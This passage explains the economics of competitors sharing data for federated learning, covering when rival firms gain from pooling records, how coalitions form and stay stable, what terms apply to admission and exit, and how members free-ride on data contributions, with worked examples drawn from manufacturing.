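
Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, start with two firms that can pool all their data or none. The more records a firm's model has learned from, the less each unit costs to make:

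```
cost per unit = a + b/n^β
```

This is the learning curve from earlier with money in place of error, so a is the unit cost with a perfect model. The price a firm can charge falls as the two firms sell more:

```
price of firm i's product = 1 − q_i − γ·q_j
```

Here q_i and q_j are the quantities the firms sell, and 1 is the highest price any customer would pay. Product similarity, γ, is how readily customers replace one firm's product with the other's. At γ = 0 the rival's sales have no effect on the firm's price, and near γ = 1 the products are almost interchangeable. When γ is negative, the products sell better together, as milling machines and cutting tools do, and sharing is always profitable.

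Suppose each firm chooses how much to produce and the market sets the prices, which economists call quantity competition. Firm i then gains from sharing if

```
(2 − γ)·(n_i^−β − (n_1 + n_2)^−β)  >  γ·(n_j^−β − n_i^−β)
```

Adding γ·(n_i^−β − (n_1 + n_2)^−β) to both sides gives a simpler rule: the firm's own saving per unit must be more than γ/2 times its rival's. The firms share only if both gain.

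Firms with equal numbers of records save equal amounts, and γ/2 is always below one half, so they always share. If one firm has 3,000 records, its rival has 1,000, and β is 1, the smaller firm saves nine times as much per unit as the larger one, so the larger firm gains only if γ is below 2/9, or about 0.22. If β is 0.5, the smaller firm saves about 6.5 times as much, and the limit rises to 0.31. The smaller firm gains at any γ.

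Suppose the highest price is €100, a is €40, and b is set so that a unit costs the smaller firm €50 with its own model. The larger firm's unit cost is then €43.33, and sharing lowers both firms' costs to €42.50 (with β = 1). At γ = 0.5, sharing raises the smaller firm's profit by 45 per cent and reduces the larger firm's by 4.7 per cent. If only the larger firm had received the better model, its profit would have risen by 3.8 per cent, which is its V. The rival's lower cost takes away 8.5 per cent, which is its L. At γ = 0.1, sharing raises the larger firm's profit by 1.7 per cent.

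The larger firm's refusal at γ = 0.5 is bad for almost everyone else. Sharing would have cut the two firms' prices from €66.89 and €69.11 to €65.50. The smaller firm would also have gained over six times what the larger one would have lost, so it could have paid the larger firm to take part. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that when firms compete on quantity, sharing raises the combined benefit to firms and customers if the firms' unit costs are close enough. In this example the costs differ by €6.67, within the limit of €8.33.

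### How much data a partner needs

Under price competition, each firm sets a price and sells whatever customers order. A machining firm that quotes for individual jobs is close to this case, while a manufacturer that must build a production line years ahead is closer to quantity competition. The rule is stricter under price competition, where the firm's own saving must exceed γ/(2 − γ²) times its rival's. The table shows how many records a partner needs, as a percentage of the firm's own, before the firm gains from sharing.

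| Product similarity γ | Quantity competition, β = 1 | Quantity competition, β = 0.5 | Price competition, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 22% | 17% | 22% |
| 0.25 | 35% | 29% | 36% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 44% | 53% |
| 0.75 | 61% | 56% | 72% |
| 0.90 | 67% | 63% | 87% |

The kind of competition hardly matters when products differ a lot. When products are nearly identical, a firm that competes on price needs a partner almost as large as itself. A lower β (a harder learning task) makes sharing easier because extra records still noticeably reduce the larger firm's costs.

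Tsoy and Konstantinov also relax several assumptions. If the model affects one firm's costs more than the other's, that firm is more willing to share. In the example with 3,000 and 1,000 records, doubling b for the larger firm alone would double the limit on γ from 0.22 to 0.44. A firm with expensive tools or long stoppages might be in this position.

A firm also risks less by helping a rival whose machines are already busy, because that rival cannot expand cheaply even when its costs fall. With identical products, quantity competition and β = 1, a partner normally needs 71 per cent as many records as the firm itself. That falls to 58 per cent if each extra unit raises the cost of the next one by as much as it lowers the market price.

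In one version of the model, each firm estimates its own average and gives the other's data the best possible weight. Differences between the firms' data don't affect the decision in this version, because they shrink both firms' savings in the same proportion and so don't change how the savings compare. The differences would still matter to a firm whose savings had to cover the cost of joining.

In the main model, both firms can profit from lower costs because customers buy more when prices fall. If customers instead spend a fixed sum on two identical products, two firms with equal costs each earn a quarter of that sum as profit, however low their costs are, and customers get the entire saving. Equal firms therefore gain nothing by sharing, and a firm with more data always loses. At the unit costs in the example, the larger firm's profit would fall from 28.7 to 25 per cent of what customers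 spend.

This variation may describe machined parts better than the main model does. A pump maker needs one shaft per pump and will not order many more just because shafts become cheaper. So the result that equal firms always share is most likely to hold where lower costs win business from outside the group, such as from importers or from firms that make the part another way.

### Sharing only some of the data

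The larger firm can share only part of its data. Tsoy and Konstantinov model two firms that compete on quantity and bargain over what fraction of its data each gives the other. They use the Nash bargaining solution, which is the deal that maximises the product of the two firms' gains. In the resulting deal, the smaller firm always shares all its data, while the larger firm does so only if the two are similar in size or their products differ enough.

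If two firms hold 3,000 and 1,000 records, with β = 1 and γ = 0.5, the larger firm shares about 7 per cent of its records, or roughly 215. At the costs used above, this raises its profit by about 2 per cent and the smaller firm's by about 9 per cent, whereas the larger firm would lose from a full exchange. The fraction shared falls quickly as the firms become less equal in size. A firm with 10,000 records would share only about twenty with a rival that has 1,000.

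In ordinary federated averaging, everyone receives the same model, so a bargain like this needs an extra step. The larger firm could contribute 215 records to the joint training and then fine-tune its own copy on the other 2,785. The smaller firm would have to accept that its partner's model was better than the one they had trained together.

### Smaller firms against a larger one

When there are three or more firms, each must also decide whom to share with. Tsoy and Konstantinov simulated a negotiation in which the largest firm proposes a coalition first, and the coalition forms only if every invited firm agrees. If the largest firm runs out of proposals, the next largest starts proposing. They drew the firms' record counts at random, solved each negotiation exactly and repeated this 10,000 times for each setting.

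When products were very different, all three firms usually formed one group. As products became more similar (higher γ), the average group shrank from nearly three firms to about 1.5, the average when two firms pair up and the third stays alone. The difficulty of the learning task had the predicted effect, but it was tiny by comparison. Results for four and five firms followed the same pattern.

In another version, each firm decides whether to join, and all those that join share with one another. A firm always gains by joining a coalition that already has more records than it does, which matters for small manufacturers. As a result, if a firm belongs to the final coalition, every firm with fewer records does too, and only the largest firms ever stay out.

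For example, if nine of the ten machining firms will train a model together anyway, the tenth goes from four failure records to 40 by joining, while its rivals go only from 36 to 40. Even if all ten sell nearly identical parts, the tenth gains about 44 times as much from its own lower costs as it loses from its rivals' lower costs (under quantity competition, with β = 0.5). Fear of helping rivals is therefore a poor reason for a firm to stay out of a coalition that will form without it.

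Small firms can also put pressure on a large one by forming a coalition. In this example, one firm has 3,000 records and two have 1,000 each, with the same cost curve as before. The table shows each firm's profit under quantity competition, as an index where 100 is its profit when nobody shares.

| Who shares | Large firm, γ = 0.5 | Each small firm, γ = 0.5 | Large firm, γ = 0.8 | Each small firm, γ = 0.8 |
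|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The two small firms | 89 | 130 | 81 | 140 |
| All three | 90 | 147 | 78 | 162 |

The large firm would prefer that nobody share, but it cannot stop the small firms from sharing with each other. Once they do, it is slightly better off joining them at γ = 0.5. It would choose all firms sharing over none sharing only if γ were below 0.18, but if the small firms are already sharing, it joins at any γ below 0.57. At γ = 0.8, it stays out and accepts stronger competitors.

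The large firm could also offer one small firm an exclusive partnership. At γ = 0.5, this would give the large firm a profit of 96 and its partner 158, so the partner would have good reason to abandon the other small firm. Two small firms that want to stay together may therefore need a contract that makes leaving expensive.

*Coopetition Against an Amazon* (Gradwohl and Tennenholtz, 2020) studies the same situation in online retail, where small shops compete with a giant that has far more data. In its simplest example, two shops each try to guess which of two goods a customer wants. The answer depends on two facts about the customer, and each shop knows only one of them. The customer buys from a shop that offers the right good, choosing at random if more than one does.

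Suppose two shops would each make the right offer to 78 per cent of customers without sharing. Both guess correctly for 60 per cent of customers, each shop alone does so for a different 18 per cent, and neither does for the remaining 4 per cent. If each sale earns €1, a shop earns an average of 48 cents per customer without sharing and 50 cents with it, a gain of 4 per cent. If a giant that always guesses correctly enters the market, the same shop earns 29 cents without sharing and 33 cents with it, a gain of 15 per cent.

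Sharing becomes more valuable because the small shops now take many of their extra sales from the giant. If only one small shop makes the right offer, it splits those customers evenly with the giant, but if both do, together they get two-thirds. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz prove that when the small firms' combined data identify every customer's taste, any sharing that is profitable without a giant is also profitable with one. When the combined data leave some uncertainty, firms that would have shared by themselves may stop once a giant arrives.

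### When the model is part of the product

Accuracy can be the very thing that a firm sells. Huang, Dachille and Liu (2024), in *When Federated Learning Meets Oligopoly Competition*, consider three firms that sell services based on their models, such as diagnoses or risk assessments. The firms decide who will train together, then set their prices, and then each customer buys from the firm that offers the best value. A customer's value for a service is

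```
value to the customer = θ × accuracy − price
```

where θ is how much accuracy is worth to that customer. Some customers care a lot and others hardly at all, with θ spread evenly between zero and a maximum. The researchers set the cost of training to zero.

Suppose three firms would all make their models more accurate by training together. If each firm had its own customers, its revenue would be proportional to its accuracy, so all three would train together. When they compete for the same customers, prices depend only on the gaps between their accuracies. The table applies the researchers' price formula to this second case, assuming the most demanding customer would pay €1,000 for perfect accuracy.

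| Firm | Accuracy alone | Price alone | Accuracy together | Price together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | €58.33 | 88% | €5.83 |
| B | 70% | €16.67 | 87% | €1.67 |
| C | 60% | €8.33 | 86% | €0.83 |

All three firms' models improve, but each firm loses 90 per cent of its revenue. The gaps in accuracy between them have shrunk to a tenth of their former size, so customers have little reason to pay more for one service than for another. Each firm keeps the same share of customers (58, 33 and 8 per cent) but can charge them only a tenth as much. If the models were equally accurate, all three prices would fall to zero.

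Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the only stable outcome is for all three firms to train separately, even though training together is free and would improve every model. They found the same outcome in an experiment that divided a standard collection of photographs among three simulated firms. Each firm got its most accurate model by training with both of the others, but the firms still preferred to train alone.

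One proposed remedy is for firms to make their services different on purpose. After the joint training, each firm may make its own model worse, for example by adding noise or using a smaller version. With three firms, the one with the best model leaves it unchanged. The middle firm aims for halfway between the other two, and the bottom firm aims to be as far below the middle as the middle is below the top. The firms keep adjusting until none of them wants to change its model again.

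For example, if the three accuracies after joint training were 88, 87 and 86.8 per cent, the third firm would lower its own model's accuracy to 86 per cent. Its price would rise from €0.28 to €0.83, and its revenue would rise by 80 per cent. The other two firms could also raise their prices. All three would still earn far less than the table shows for training alone, so the remedy does not always rescue a coalition.

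In the researchers' experiment, the remedy led two of the three firms to train together. Compared with the outcome without it, the best model's accuracy rose by 20.6 per cent, the firms' total revenue by 14.4 per cent, and the combined benefit to firms and customers by 10.9 per cent. Customers were 9.8 per cent worse off, because prices rose by more than the better service was worth to them. In another experiment, with less similar data and different assumptions about customers, accuracy rose by 22.3 per cent and the combined benefit by 19.5 per cent.

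Manufacturers would have trouble using this remedy. A company that knowingly sold a less reliable failure warning than it could provide might be liable when a machine broke down. The firms would also need to know one another's accuracy. Even though each firm adjusts its own model independently, a competition authority might still object to rivals exchanging quality figures and then using them to make their products differ in quality. Offering different features or warning times would be a more natural way to differentiate their products.

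Competition can also make members contribute less without keeping them out of the coalition. In *Cooperate to Compete* (Nguyen, Huynh and Pham, 2026), members decided how much synthetic data to generate for the joint training. The more strongly they competed, the less data they generated and the lower their total benefit was.

### An established firm and a newcomer

Customers usually have other reasons to prefer one supplier, such as location or familiarity. *Coopetition in Heterogeneous Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Dachille and Liu, 2024) includes these preferences in a two-period model. An established firm sells alone in the first period, a newcomer arrives in the second, and the two then decide whether to train together. Customers lie along a line with one firm at each end, and each customer loses some value in proportion to the distance from the firm it buys from. Two firms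 with identical models can therefore still charge for their services.

The firms train together only if the gain from better models outweighs the loss from tougher competition. In simulations, they trained together on two collections of everyday photographs, whichever way the researchers divided the data. On one collection, when the firms had similar data, joint training raised the established firm's accuracy from 61 to 70 per cent and the newcomer's from 58 to 70 per cent.

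The firms did not train together on images of skin disease, where each was already about 77 per cent accurate and would have reached about 80 per cent. The improvement in percentage points does not fully explain the difference. With the harder of the two photograph collections, the established firm agreed to share for a gain of only four points, from 17 to 21 per cent. A firm seems more likely to share when the gain is large relative to its existing accuracy.

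The established firm sometimes also did better by setting its first-period price so high that nobody bought, then selling the improved service in the second period. This result depends on each customer buying only once. A maker that sells maintenance warnings by yearly subscription would have much less reason to wait.

### Watching market share instead of profit

A manager may not know the demand curve but will usually know the firm's market share. Wu and Yu (2021) use market share in *MarS-FL* to judge whether a coalition of competitors can work. They call a market "δ-stable" if no firm's share falls by more than δ after joint training.

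In this model of the market, some customers stay loyal, some leave, and the rest choose again along with any new customers. Each firm's share of the customers who are choosing equals its share of the total improvement in the firms' models, so a firm that accounts for 30 per cent of the improvement gets 30 per cent of them.

Suppose three firms have 50, 30 and 20 of a market's 100 customers. Eighty per cent of each firm's customers are loyal, 2 per cent leave, and ten new customers arrive, so 28 of the new total of 108 customers are undecided. The largest firm keeps 40 loyal customers and needs another 14 to hold its half of the market. That is half of the undecided customers, so it needs half of the total improvement. If it can tolerate losing two percentage points of market share, it still needs 42 per cent of the improvement.

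An ordinary shared model is unlikely to keep market shares stable, because the firm with the most data gains least. If three firms have 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 records and β is 0.5, the largest gets only 17 per cent of the total improvement. Its market share falls from 50 to 41 per cent, while the smallest firm's rises from 20 to 28 per cent. To prevent these shifts, the coalition would have to give members different models or different amounts of data. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) proposes contracts that do this to hold relative market shares constant.

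Wu and Yu find that stable shares are possible under a wide range of conditions, and easiest to achieve when customers are loyal and the market grows slowly. But this shows only that some division of the improvement would work, and a coalition may have no practical way to produce that division.

Tsoy and Konstantinov object that the approach does not explain how a better model changes the market. It can therefore measure a coalition's effect on a firm afterwards but cannot predict it. Huang and colleagues add that the approach leaves out firms' pricing decisions, which are the main source of harm in their own model.

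Two of its assumptions are also hard to accept. The first is that customers respond to improvement rather than quality, so a firm that goes from 70 to 80 per cent accuracy attracts more of them than one that goes from 97 to 98. *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (2026) more plausibly ties market share to how well each firm's model performs relative to its rivals'. The second is that a firm's contribution leaves its rivals' models unchanged. Wu and Yu rely on this to prove that every firm should contribute all its data, but competitors hesitate to contribute because doing so could improve their rivals' models.

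### Why the models disagree

In Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, better quality has the same effect as lower cost if it lets customers get more use from each unit. A cutting tool that lasts 25 per cent longer for the same money, for example, is equivalent to one that costs 20 per cent less per hour of cutting. Rivals may therefore have reason to share models that improve products in this way, as well as models that cut costs.

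Tsoy and Konstantinov's model differs from that of Huang and colleagues in two other assumptions. The first is how much the firms still differ after they share. Tsoy and Konstantinov keep γ fixed, so the products remain as different as they were before. In the three-firm model of Huang and colleagues, accuracy is the only difference between the firms, and sharing removes most of it. Huang and colleagues also modeled an established firm and a newcomer, with other reasons to prefer one supplier over another, and in that model the firms often did train together.

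The other assumption is about the size of the market. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's main model, customers buy more as prices fall. In the competitive version of Huang and colleagues' three-firm model, every customer always buys exactly one service, so better machine-learning models cannot bring in new business. Tsoy and Konstantinov's variation with fixed spending leads to a similarly discouraging result, even though its firms use machine learning only to cut costs.

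A manufacturer can therefore ask what would happen if all its competitors had the same model. If customers would still have good reasons to buy from it, and lower prices or better products would bring the industry more business, it risks little by sharing with firms of similar size. If the model is its main advantage and the market will not grow, it should probably train alone.

**Predictive maintenance** in a firm's own plant mostly fits Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, because customers buy parts and do not care how the firm maintains its spindles. The ten machining firms also have similar numbers of records, which favours sharing. Sharing is riskiest for workshops that quote for the same drawings in the same town, because their products are nearly identical and most of the savings may go to their customers. Customers do notice on-time delivery, which maintenance affects, so a firm that wins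 orders mainly because it is never late would give up part of that advantage by sharing.

**Inspection** models may or may not improve the boards customers receive, depending on which mistakes they prevent. A model that only removed more false alarms, like the one Rachinger and colleagues tested, would save a manufacturer some checking, but its customers would see no difference. A model that caught more real faults would also improve the boards customers receive. If a manufacturer charges more because its boards fail less often, sharing such a model could erode that premium.

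Smart products are closest to the model of Huang and colleagues, because customers can compare the predictions directly. Helping rivals is most dangerous for a company that sells only a failure-warning service. A machine maker is better protected because its customers also care about precision, repairs and price. Robots are a mixed case, because experience from one customer's site can make a robot more productive at the next. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026) therefore models robotics firms as competing on quantity, and lets them agree on sharing before they decide how much capacity to build.

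Makers of smart products could also share only the parts of a model that customers do not consider when comparing products. Competing machine makers might jointly train the part that recognises a faulty sensor or cleans up a vibration signal. Each could then use it to build its own failure warnings, and keep private the records that make those warnings better than its rivals'.

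## When do existing members want newcomers, and on what terms?

A firm that wants to join a coalition usually needs the members' consent, and they may have little reason to give it. Suppose a tenth machining firm, with four failure records, asks to join a coalition of nine. Its records would improve the members' model only slightly, while the new firm, a competitor, would get a much better model than it could train alone.

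In Tsoy and Konstantinov's model of quantity competition, the rule for two firms also works for nine equal members. Each gains from admitting the newcomer only if its own saving per unit is more than γ/2 times the newcomer's, where γ is product similarity. With β = 0.5, the newcomer saves about 40 times as much per unit as a member does, so the nine want it only if γ is about 0.05 or lower. The earlier result that small firms always join comes from a version of the model in which nobody needs permission, whereas in the version with invitations, a small firm may never receive one.

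### Clubs

James Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965) describes groups that limit their own size because they share a good that many people can use together but that becomes crowded. The Fraser Institute's *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) explains the theory with a swimming pool. Each new member lowers the others' share of the cost, but beyond some point also leaves them less room to swim. The members have to choose the sizes of the pool and the club together, because a larger pool suits a larger club.

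Suppose a club's swimming pool costs €12,000 a year to run, and sharing it with one more person bothers each member as much as losing €30 a year. With ten members, each pays €1,200 and bears €270 of crowding, a total of €1,470. The total falls to €1,170 with twenty members and rises back to €1,470 with forty. It is lowest at twenty, so the club should stop growing there.

A new member doesn't crowd a shared model the way a new swimmer crowds a pool, and it brings records as well as money. Existing members may still want to limit their number because a newcomer competes with them or has data that don't suit their machines. Unlike crowding, which affects every swimmer, competition harms only the members that sell to the same customers as the newcomer.

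Suppose seven members pay a coordinator €56,000 a year, or €8,000 each. An eighth firm would cut each member's share to €7,000 and make the model worth €900 a year more to each of them. But it sells in the same town as two of the members and would take €5,000 of profit a year from each. The other five would gain €1,900 each, and the two would lose €3,100 each. The seven together would gain €3,300, so they could all benefit if the five paid the two a little over €6,200 out of their combined gain of €9,500.

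Buchanan favoured this kind of arrangement. As *James Buchanan* (Marciano, 2021) explains, he wanted people to pay for a shared good according to what it was worth to them, and he saw unanimous consent as the way to ensure that nobody lost. Paul Samuelson objected that people would understate its worth to them in order to pay less. In the example, the two rivals could instead exaggerate their losses and hold out for almost €4,750 each. Buchanan thought that cooperation was easier in small groups, where each person considers how the others will respond. Seven firms are a small group, but if each has a veto, a single stubborn member can keep the eighth firm out.

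### Cartels

d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, call a cartel stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to enter. The cartel in their model restricts its output to raise the market price, while outsiders sell as much as they like at that price. In one of their examples, the only stable cartel has three members, provided the industry has at least four firms. The table applies this example to an industry of ten, where 100 is a firm's profit without a cartel.

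| Cartel members | Profit of each member | Profit of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 101.0 | 102.0 |
| 3 | 102.3 | 104.7 |
| 4 | 104.2 | 108.5 |

If a firm left the cartel of three, the price would drop and the firm's profit would fall from 102.3 to 102.0. An outsider's profit would fall from 104.7 to 104.2 if it joined.

In this model, outsiders earn more than members, and members always want more firms to join. When firms share a federated learning model, members often earn more than outsiders and don't want more firms to join, so a coalition can stop growing even though outsiders want to join. It grows only if an outsider wants to join and the members are willing to admit it. A coalition may therefore be small because few firms want to join or because its members turn firms away, and a government subsidy for joining costs would help only in the first case.

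d'Aspremont and colleagues prove that identical firms can always form a stable cartel. One can start with a single firm and add others for as long as an outsider wants to join. The last firm to join will not want to leave, since it has just gained by joining. Data coalitions offer no such guarantee. In *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels* (2026), where firms also choose how strongly to protect their data, there can be conditions under which no coalition is stable. Finding a stable one often means checking every possible group, of which there are 1,024 for ten firms and more than a billion for thirty.

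### When customers all choose the best model

*The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets*, by Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues, studies firms that compete for a market of fixed size. In the simplest version, every customer buys from the firm with the most accurate model, and firms tied for first split the customers equally.

Suppose there are three equal firms. If two of them share their data, their models beat the third firm's and each gets half the market. If they admit the third firm, all three models are equally good and each firm gets a third of the market. The existing members would accept this only if admitting the third firm made the whole market at least 50 per cent larger, which cannot happen in this economic model.

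With ten equal firms, six is the smallest group that is sure to win the market, so six share their data and four stay out. Each of the six gets 16.7 per cent of the market. Five firms would each get 20 per cent if they won, but if the other five also pooled their data, the two groups would tie and every firm would get 10 per cent.

Tang and colleagues prove that a stable arrangement always exists in this kind of market, even when firms have different amounts of data. They consider every group that could at least match the outsiders if the outsiders pooled everything. They then pick the one that gives each member the largest market share, or the largest such group if several tie. Outsiders alone could not beat this group, so a rival group would have to attract one of its members, and no group can offer that firm a larger share.

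The researchers also tested a quick way to find a stable group, which starts with all the firms and repeatedly removes the least accurate. They divided 20,640 records on Californian housing among twelve simulated firms, each with only some of the facts needed to predict house prices. The method found a stable group in all 30 trials, and in 89 per cent of 200 trials with randomly generated values. Because they calculated accuracy from a formula and assumed how firms behave, the experiment shows only that stable groups can be easy to compute.

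### When customers respond gradually

In a second version of the model, some customers still buy from less accurate firms. Each firm's market share is proportional to its accuracy, or to some increasing function of it. Even a small improvement now wins some customers, so an excluded firm is willing to give a lot of data for a little in return.

In the three-firm example, the accuracy of a firm's model depends on how much data the firm receives from others. The excluded firm can offer one of the two members all its data in return for only a tenth of that member's data. That member's market share would rise from 50 to 91 per cent, and the excluded firm's from zero to 9 per cent. The other member would be left with no market share, and could then make a similar offer itself.

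Sharing among all firms is not stable either. If ten equal firms all share, each gets 10 per cent of the market, but seven of them could leave together and get 12.5 per cent each. Tang and colleagues prove that no arrangement is stable in this version with three or more equal firms. Full sharing comes closest because it leaves breakaway groups the least to gain. With ten firms, no breakaway group can raise every member's sales by more than 25 per cent, so an exit fee worth more than a quarter of a firm's sales would keep all ten together.

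A much smaller fee might be enough in practice, because the example assumes that accuracy rises in proportion to the number of partners. Suppose instead that each firm has four records and accuracy is 1 − 1/√n, where n is the number of records used to train the model. Firms would then gain most by breaking away in a group of eight, but each would raise its market share only from 10 to 10.4 per cent.

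Stability returns if every group has to split its revenue equally among its members. In the three-firm example, the member that received the outsider's data would have to share its extra sales with the outsider. Each would end up with 50 per cent of the market, so the member would have no reason to switch. With ten equal firms, a group of seven and a group of three would be stable, but not open, since the three would still like to join the seven. Equal sharing also works only if breakaway groups have to do it too, and it would probably be illegal because rivals that pooled their revenue would have so little reason to compete.

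### If outsiders respond less harshly

Tang and colleagues assume that a group thinking of leaving expects all the firms outside it to pool their data, which is the worst case for the group. This assumption makes leaving less attractive. The finding that no arrangement is stable when customers respond gradually doesn't depend on this assumption, since some firms would leave even if they expected the worst case.

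The stability of the group of six depends on the threat that an expelled member would join the four outsiders. Without that threat, five of the six could expel the sixth, still beat the outsiders and get 20 per cent of the market each. If the expelled firm joined the four, the two groups would tie and every firm would get 10 per cent. The five outsiders would have good reason to work together, because each would otherwise sell nothing, but they would need time to set up a coalition. Until then, each remaining member would have 3.3 percentage points more of the market than it had in the group of six, and afterwards 6.7 points less. Over six years, expelling a member would benefit the remaining members only if the outsiders took more than four years to respond, so the threat should usually be enough to deter them.

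The model also assumes that firms that part ways lose the use of each other's data, and this assumption matters more for federated learning. In practice, an expelled firm would still have a copy of the federated model, trained on all six firms' records. If it shared that copy with the four outsiders, they could combine it with their own records and overtake the five remaining firms. Expelling a competitor could easily backfire unless the contract required it to delete its copy and the others could check that it had.

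### Keeping competitors in separate groups

*Free-Rider and Conflict Aware Collaboration Formation for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents FedEgoists, a method that sorts firms into groups whose members don't compete with each other. A firm may benefit from others only if at least one other firm benefits from it. No firm may contribute to a competitor, or to any firm that supports a competitor. The second rule includes supporters because if firm A improves firm B's model, and B's updates improve the model of A's competitor C, then A's data also help C.

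The method has four steps:

1. The coordinator estimates how useful each firm's data are to every other firm. It trains a network that can produce a model for any weighting of the firms' data, and finds the weighting that works best for each firm.
2. Each firm tells the coordinator in confidence which others it competes with.
3. The coordinator forms groups without competitors, then splits them so that within each group every firm's data help every other firm, directly or through a chain of partners.
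4. It merges groups as long as the larger group still follows both rules and somebody gains.

The researchers prove that no groups could then merge to anyone's benefit without breaking a rule. The proof does not show whether a single firm would rather switch to another group.

They tested the method on two collections of photographs, each divided among ten simulated firms, with 5 to 40 per cent of the pairs of firms competing. In 19 of 20 settings, average accuracy was higher than when firms trained alone, by up to five percentage points. In the remaining setting, it was 2.7 points lower. Accuracy was no worse when 40 per cent of pairs competed than when 5 per cent did, which suggests that a few suitable partners provide most of the benefit.

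In another test, on artificial data, four firms had 2,000 records each and four had 100 each. Compared with training alone, the method reduced the small firms' mean squared error by 65 to 76 per cent and the large firms' by 14 to 28 per cent. So a small firm can gain a lot even if it cannot work with every large one.

The test closest to a real coalition used records from ten American hospitals to predict which intensive-care patients would die. The researchers assumed that three pairs of large hospitals competed. The method put eight hospitals in one group and two large ones in another. The average score was 74.8, compared with 58.0 when hospitals trained alone, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The best of the other methods reached 72.6, but the researchers ran those in smaller groups, before the merging step. One small hospital scored 56.9, compared with 68.0 when it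 trained alone. Results for some hospitals varied widely between runs, so the small lead over the other methods could be due to chance.

All five small hospitals ended up in the larger group, although they competed with nobody and could have joined either. Large rivals may therefore compete to attract neutral partners.

FedEgoists suits an industry in which most firms serve different markets. If all ten machining firms competed with one another, it would not group any of them together. That is too strict, because in Tsoy and Konstantinov's main model two equal competitors always gain from sharing when a better model lowers their costs. FedEgoists classes two firms as either competitors or not, but the harm depends on how similar their products are and how much each firm gains.

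### Admission and exit terms

A coalition that does not want a newcomer on equal terms may accept it on other terms. In the example of the ten machining firms, suppose nine are already members, with 36 records between them. Suppose also that no customer would pay more than €100 for a part, and that a part costs €50 to make with a model trained on four records and €40 with a perfect model. The table shows the minimum for each term that would leave the nine no worse off under quantity competition (with β = 0.5), if they used that term alone. The fee and the wait are for a newcomer with four records.

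| Product similarity γ | Records the newcomer must bring | Yearly fee, as a share of its extra profit | Wait for the model, as a share of the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7 | 18% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 11 | 53% | 80% |
| 0.50 | 16 | 92% | 90% |

Minimum data requirements admit firms that already have good models and exclude the small firms that most need a better one. The average member has only four records, so even at γ = 0.10 the nine members would require more records than most of them contributed. A coalition that wants to keep growing could instead give more weight to records of rare failures or unusual materials, so that a small firm with that experience could qualify.

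With an entry fee, members can admit any firm that gains more than they lose. At γ = 0.10, the newcomer would keep 82 per cent of its extra profit and could probably cover its joining cost. At γ = 0.50, it would keep only 8 per cent, so close competitors would usually stay out. Fees also exclude firms that are short of cash. Splitting the fee equally is simple, but the members that lose most may still object. In the earlier example, the two rivals would object if all seven members received equal shares of the eighth firm's fee. Buchanan's individual prices would direct the money to the members that lose most.

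With delayed access, the newcomer contributes its records at once but gets the model later. Members gain slightly while it waits and lose once it has the model. At γ = 0.50, their profits would first rise by 0.8 per cent and then fall to 6.8 per cent below the starting point, so the newcomer would have to wait nine years out of ten. Delay works better for firms whose products differ more, or when the model will be useful for a long time. It keeps out firms with an urgent problem, such as a new factory that has no records yet.

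A field-of-use limit restricts what a member may do with the model. A firm that makes both pump shafts and medical implants could join a coalition of pump-shaft makers on condition that it used the model only on its implant machines. The coalition could then admit rivals that also make other products, but a firm that made only pump shafts would have no reason to join. The limit is hard to enforce if the same machine makes both products. Limits that reserve particular customers or regions for the founders could amount to illegal market sharing.

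Who can refuse a newcomer depends on the coalition's voting rules. With a majority vote, the coalition of seven would admit the eighth firm by five votes to two. If each founder had a veto, the two rivals could block it even though the group as a whole would gain. Under majority voting, the rivals could not undo the harm by leaving, because the newcomer would still have the model and the rivals would no longer get its updates. A firm that foresaw this might refuse to join. The contract could therefore let each founder name its direct competitors and veto only those firms.

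Newcomers without a vote also take a risk, because once they have paid the one-off joining costs, the founders could raise their yearly fees without driving them out. A contract that fixed the fees for several years would make joining safer.

Exit terms must cover both the leaver's data and its copy of the model. Removing a member's contribution usually means retraining the model without that member's records. If the machining firm with six failures left the coalition of ten, the shared model's reducible error would rise by about 8 per cent (with β = 0.5). A right to removal helps recruit cautious firms that want to try membership first. But it may deter firms that need to rely on the model for years, and it gives more bargaining power to any group that threatens to leave, because the others would lose that group's records.

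A coalition could compromise by keeping the current model and leaving the departed member's records out of the next version. The departed member could keep its copy but receive no updates, so the copy would gradually lose value as machines and materials changed. If the members were close competitors, those remaining would probably insist that it delete the copy at once.

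## What stops members from contributing too little or misreporting?

Every member gets the shared model, however many records it put in. Preparing records costs money, so each member would rather leave the work to the others. To see how far this free riding goes, suppose that a firm's yearly loss is

```
loss = b/N + c·n
```

where N is the number of records the model learned from and n is the number this firm prepared. The first term is the cost of the model's mistakes, and the second is the cost of preparing records. Let b be 10,000 and c be 1, so that one unit is the cost of preparing one record.

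A firm on its own keeps preparing records as long as each one saves more than it costs. Suppose each record costs 1 to prepare, and mistakes cost the firm 10,000/n when it has n records. One more record then saves about 10,000/n², which falls to 1 at n = 100. The firm stops there, losing 100 to mistakes and spending 100 on preparation.

If ten such firms share everything, one more record saves each of them b/N², but the firm that prepares it counts only its own saving. The ten therefore stop at 100 records in total. If each firm counted the savings of all ten, together they would prepare √(10 × 10,000), or about 316.

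| | Records per firm | Records behind the model | Loss from mistakes | Cost of records | Total loss per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm alone | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Sharing, each firm choosing for itself | 10 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Sharing, joint optimum | 31.6 | 316 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 63.2 |

Firms still benefit from joining, because each gets a model as good as the one it had before for a tenth of the work. The coalition achieves about two-thirds of the possible saving, but no member's model improves. Experiments cannot reveal this problem if every simulated member trains on all its data.

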